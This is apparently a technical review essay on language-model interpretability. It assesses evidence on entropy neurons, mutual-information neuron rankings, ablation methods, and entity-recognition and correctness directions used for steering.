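Mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of at most 1% of answers. Tighidet and colleagues compared this effect with that of ablating 100 random sets of neurons, and conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role. The entropy neurons had more effect than about 98 or 99 of the random sets in three models, but only about 91 and 92 in Mistral and Pythia.

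We should expect small effects here because the models always generated the most probable token, and an entropy neuron by definition rarely changes which token that is. Measuring the probabilities of the copied and remembered answers would have been a more sensitive test.

The evidence on copying is also narrower than the paper suggests. In four models, ablation made answers that matched neither source more likely to become copies, with the largest effect in Llama-3-8B (6.2%, against 0.2% for random neurons). But compared with ablating random neurons, it caused more switching from memory to copying only in Mistral and Phi, and less in GPT-2 and Llama.

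The extreme values in the table show why the choice of ablation matters. Changing about ten neurons in Llama-3-8B altered either 0.5% or 99.5% of answers, depending on the replacement value. A very large activation may magnify a neuron's small direct effect on the logits enough to change their order. A result like 99.5% therefore provides little evidence about what the neurons do at their usual activations.

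*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why chat-tuned models differ in confidence from their base models. It selected ten neurons per model from the quarter with the largest weights, found that the base and tuned models mostly shared them, and concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But tuning can make a neuron more or less active without changing its weights, by changing its inputs. Comparing the two models' activations on the same text would test this. Selecting only neurons with large weights could also miss entropy neurons in models like Llama-3-8B.

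Everything above concerns confidence in the next token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this kind of calibration from how a model works out the confidence it states in words. Stated confidence might just reflect the token probabilities, or it might draw on separate signals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) studies stated confidence by adding vectors to the hidden state to shift it, so it intervenes on directions rather than neurons.

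### Would mutual information find them?

Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons by examining weights and then intervening on the neurons, without using a label for uncertainty. They used mutual information in the same paper, but to find neurons that track a token's position, following Voita and colleagues.

Whether an MI ranking would also find entropy neurons depends on when they fire. Suppose that half of all tokens are in repeated text and half are in ordinary text, and that an entropy neuron fires on every token in one kind of text and never in the other. Without the neuron, 10% of tokens in repeated text and 50% of tokens in ordinary text would have high entropy. The table gives the neuron's MI with the label "high entropy".

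| Neuron fires on | Effect when it fires | High entropy, repeated text | High entropy, ordinary text | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | None | 10% | 50% | 0.147 |
| Repeated text | Raises entropy | 30% | 50% | 0.030 |
| Repeated text | Raises entropy more | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ordinary text | Raises entropy | 10% | 70% | 0.296 |

A neuron that fires on repeated text and has no effect gets a higher MI score than one that fires on the same tokens and raises entropy. If the second neuron raises entropy enough that repeated and other text have high entropy equally often, its MI falls to zero, although ablating it would move 40% of the repeated tokens from high entropy to low. In the second row, the neuron's AUROC for high entropy is about 0.40, so a researcher would probably label it a confidence neuron even though it raises entropy.

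Neuron 11.2378 resembles the neuron in the second row, because it is most active when the model would otherwise be very confident. The ranking should work better for a neuron like the one in the last row, which raises entropy when it is already high, because this effect strengthens the association that MI measures.

Entropy neurons should rank even lower when the label is whether the model's answer is wrong. They rarely change the most probable token, so they have little influence on whether the model's top answer is right. Any MI between their activations and errors would come mainly from the kind of text on which they fire. A neuron that responds to obscure names could easily rank higher without affecting confidence.

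The ranking by Ji and colleagues might have detected entropy neurons indirectly. They used the last-layer output of Llama2-7B, which includes the null space, and Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in that model. But a null direction can be spread over many of the 4,096 coordinates, so each might carry only a small share of the signal. Measuring how much of each of the eight top coordinates lies in the null space would be a simple check.

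### Removing neurons in order of their information

Removing neurons in order of their MI scores is a direct test of whether high MI indicates importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) did this in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, using small networks they trained to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and objects (CIFAR-10). They calculated the MI between the image's class and whether each neuron was on or off, then set neurons to zero one after another and measured the drop in accuracy.

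High mutual information (MI) was a poor guide to a neuron's importance when all the neurons in a network were ranked together. In ReLU networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the neurons with the lowest MI first did about as much damage as removing neurons at random. In networks trained with dropout, it did more damage than random removal.

Removing neurons in order of their mutual information with the class, lowest first, removed most of the first layer, because neurons in later layers usually scored higher. But many of the later neurons were redundant, while the rest of the network depended on the first layer even though its neurons had low scores individually.

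Within a layer, MI was often a much better guide to which neurons mattered for accuracy. In a ReLU network trained on digits with dropout, the researchers removed 80 of the 100 first-layer neurons. Compared with removing neurons at random, accuracy was 21.9 percentage points higher when they removed those with the lowest MI and 47.4 points lower when they removed those with the highest. In the second layer, the order of removal hardly mattered because so many neurons could replace one another.

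The relationship was weaker in networks with sigmoid activation functions, and the researchers found no clear relationship in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, removing neurons with low MI did no better than removing those with high MI. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the useful information in that layer might come from combinations of neurons.

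One CIFAR-10 network also shows that a few neurons can be sufficient without being necessary. In its fourth layer, the roughly 100 highest-scoring neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. A test that only kept the top 100 would make the information look localised, and one that only removed them would understate their importance.

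Recording only whether a neuron was on or off also hid some important neurons. In another CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the second-layer neurons had zero MI, yet removing them reduced accuracy. They were probably always on and carried information in how active they were.

For language models, this suggests comparing MI scores within each layer before comparing them across layers. The results may not carry over fully, because information about the class is likely to help an image classifier output the class, whereas information about whether its own answer is wrong may not help a language model predict text.

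### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

A direction across many neurons or coordinates can also change a model's behaviour. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, whose learned features each correspond to a direction in the hidden state. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

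Ferrando and colleagues found these directions using autoencoders trained on the base model, but changing the directions in the chat-tuned version affected whether it refused to answer. They suggest that chat tuning reused an existing mechanism. They also found that the directions disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the last token, where the model uses them.

This signal is closer than an entropy neuron to what most people would mean by uncertainty, because it concerns missing knowledge and intervening on it changes whether the model attempts an answer. But recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it, and changing how often the model refuses doesn't by itself make its answers more accurate.

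Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, again using learned features rather than individual neurons. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar entities suppress them. Activating the familiar-entity features on a question about an unfamiliar name could make the model invent an answer. On this account, some hallucinations occur because a familiar name suppresses refusal even though the model lacks the relevant fact.

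Steering along directions for correctness, rather than recognition, has had mixed results. The attempts to steer medical models failed, but *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that shifting the hidden state along a learned correctness direction improved both accuracy and calibration in three models. Changing one layer was enough, and combining several layers added little.

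*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), another study of medical models, found that removing a direction associated with one type of failure lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on 1,273 questions. On a subset of 300, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing any of ten random directions lowered it by at most 2.0 points. With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so more random directions would make the result more convincing. If the result holds, the direction either overlaps with something the model needs for correct answers or is itself necessary for them, but this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.
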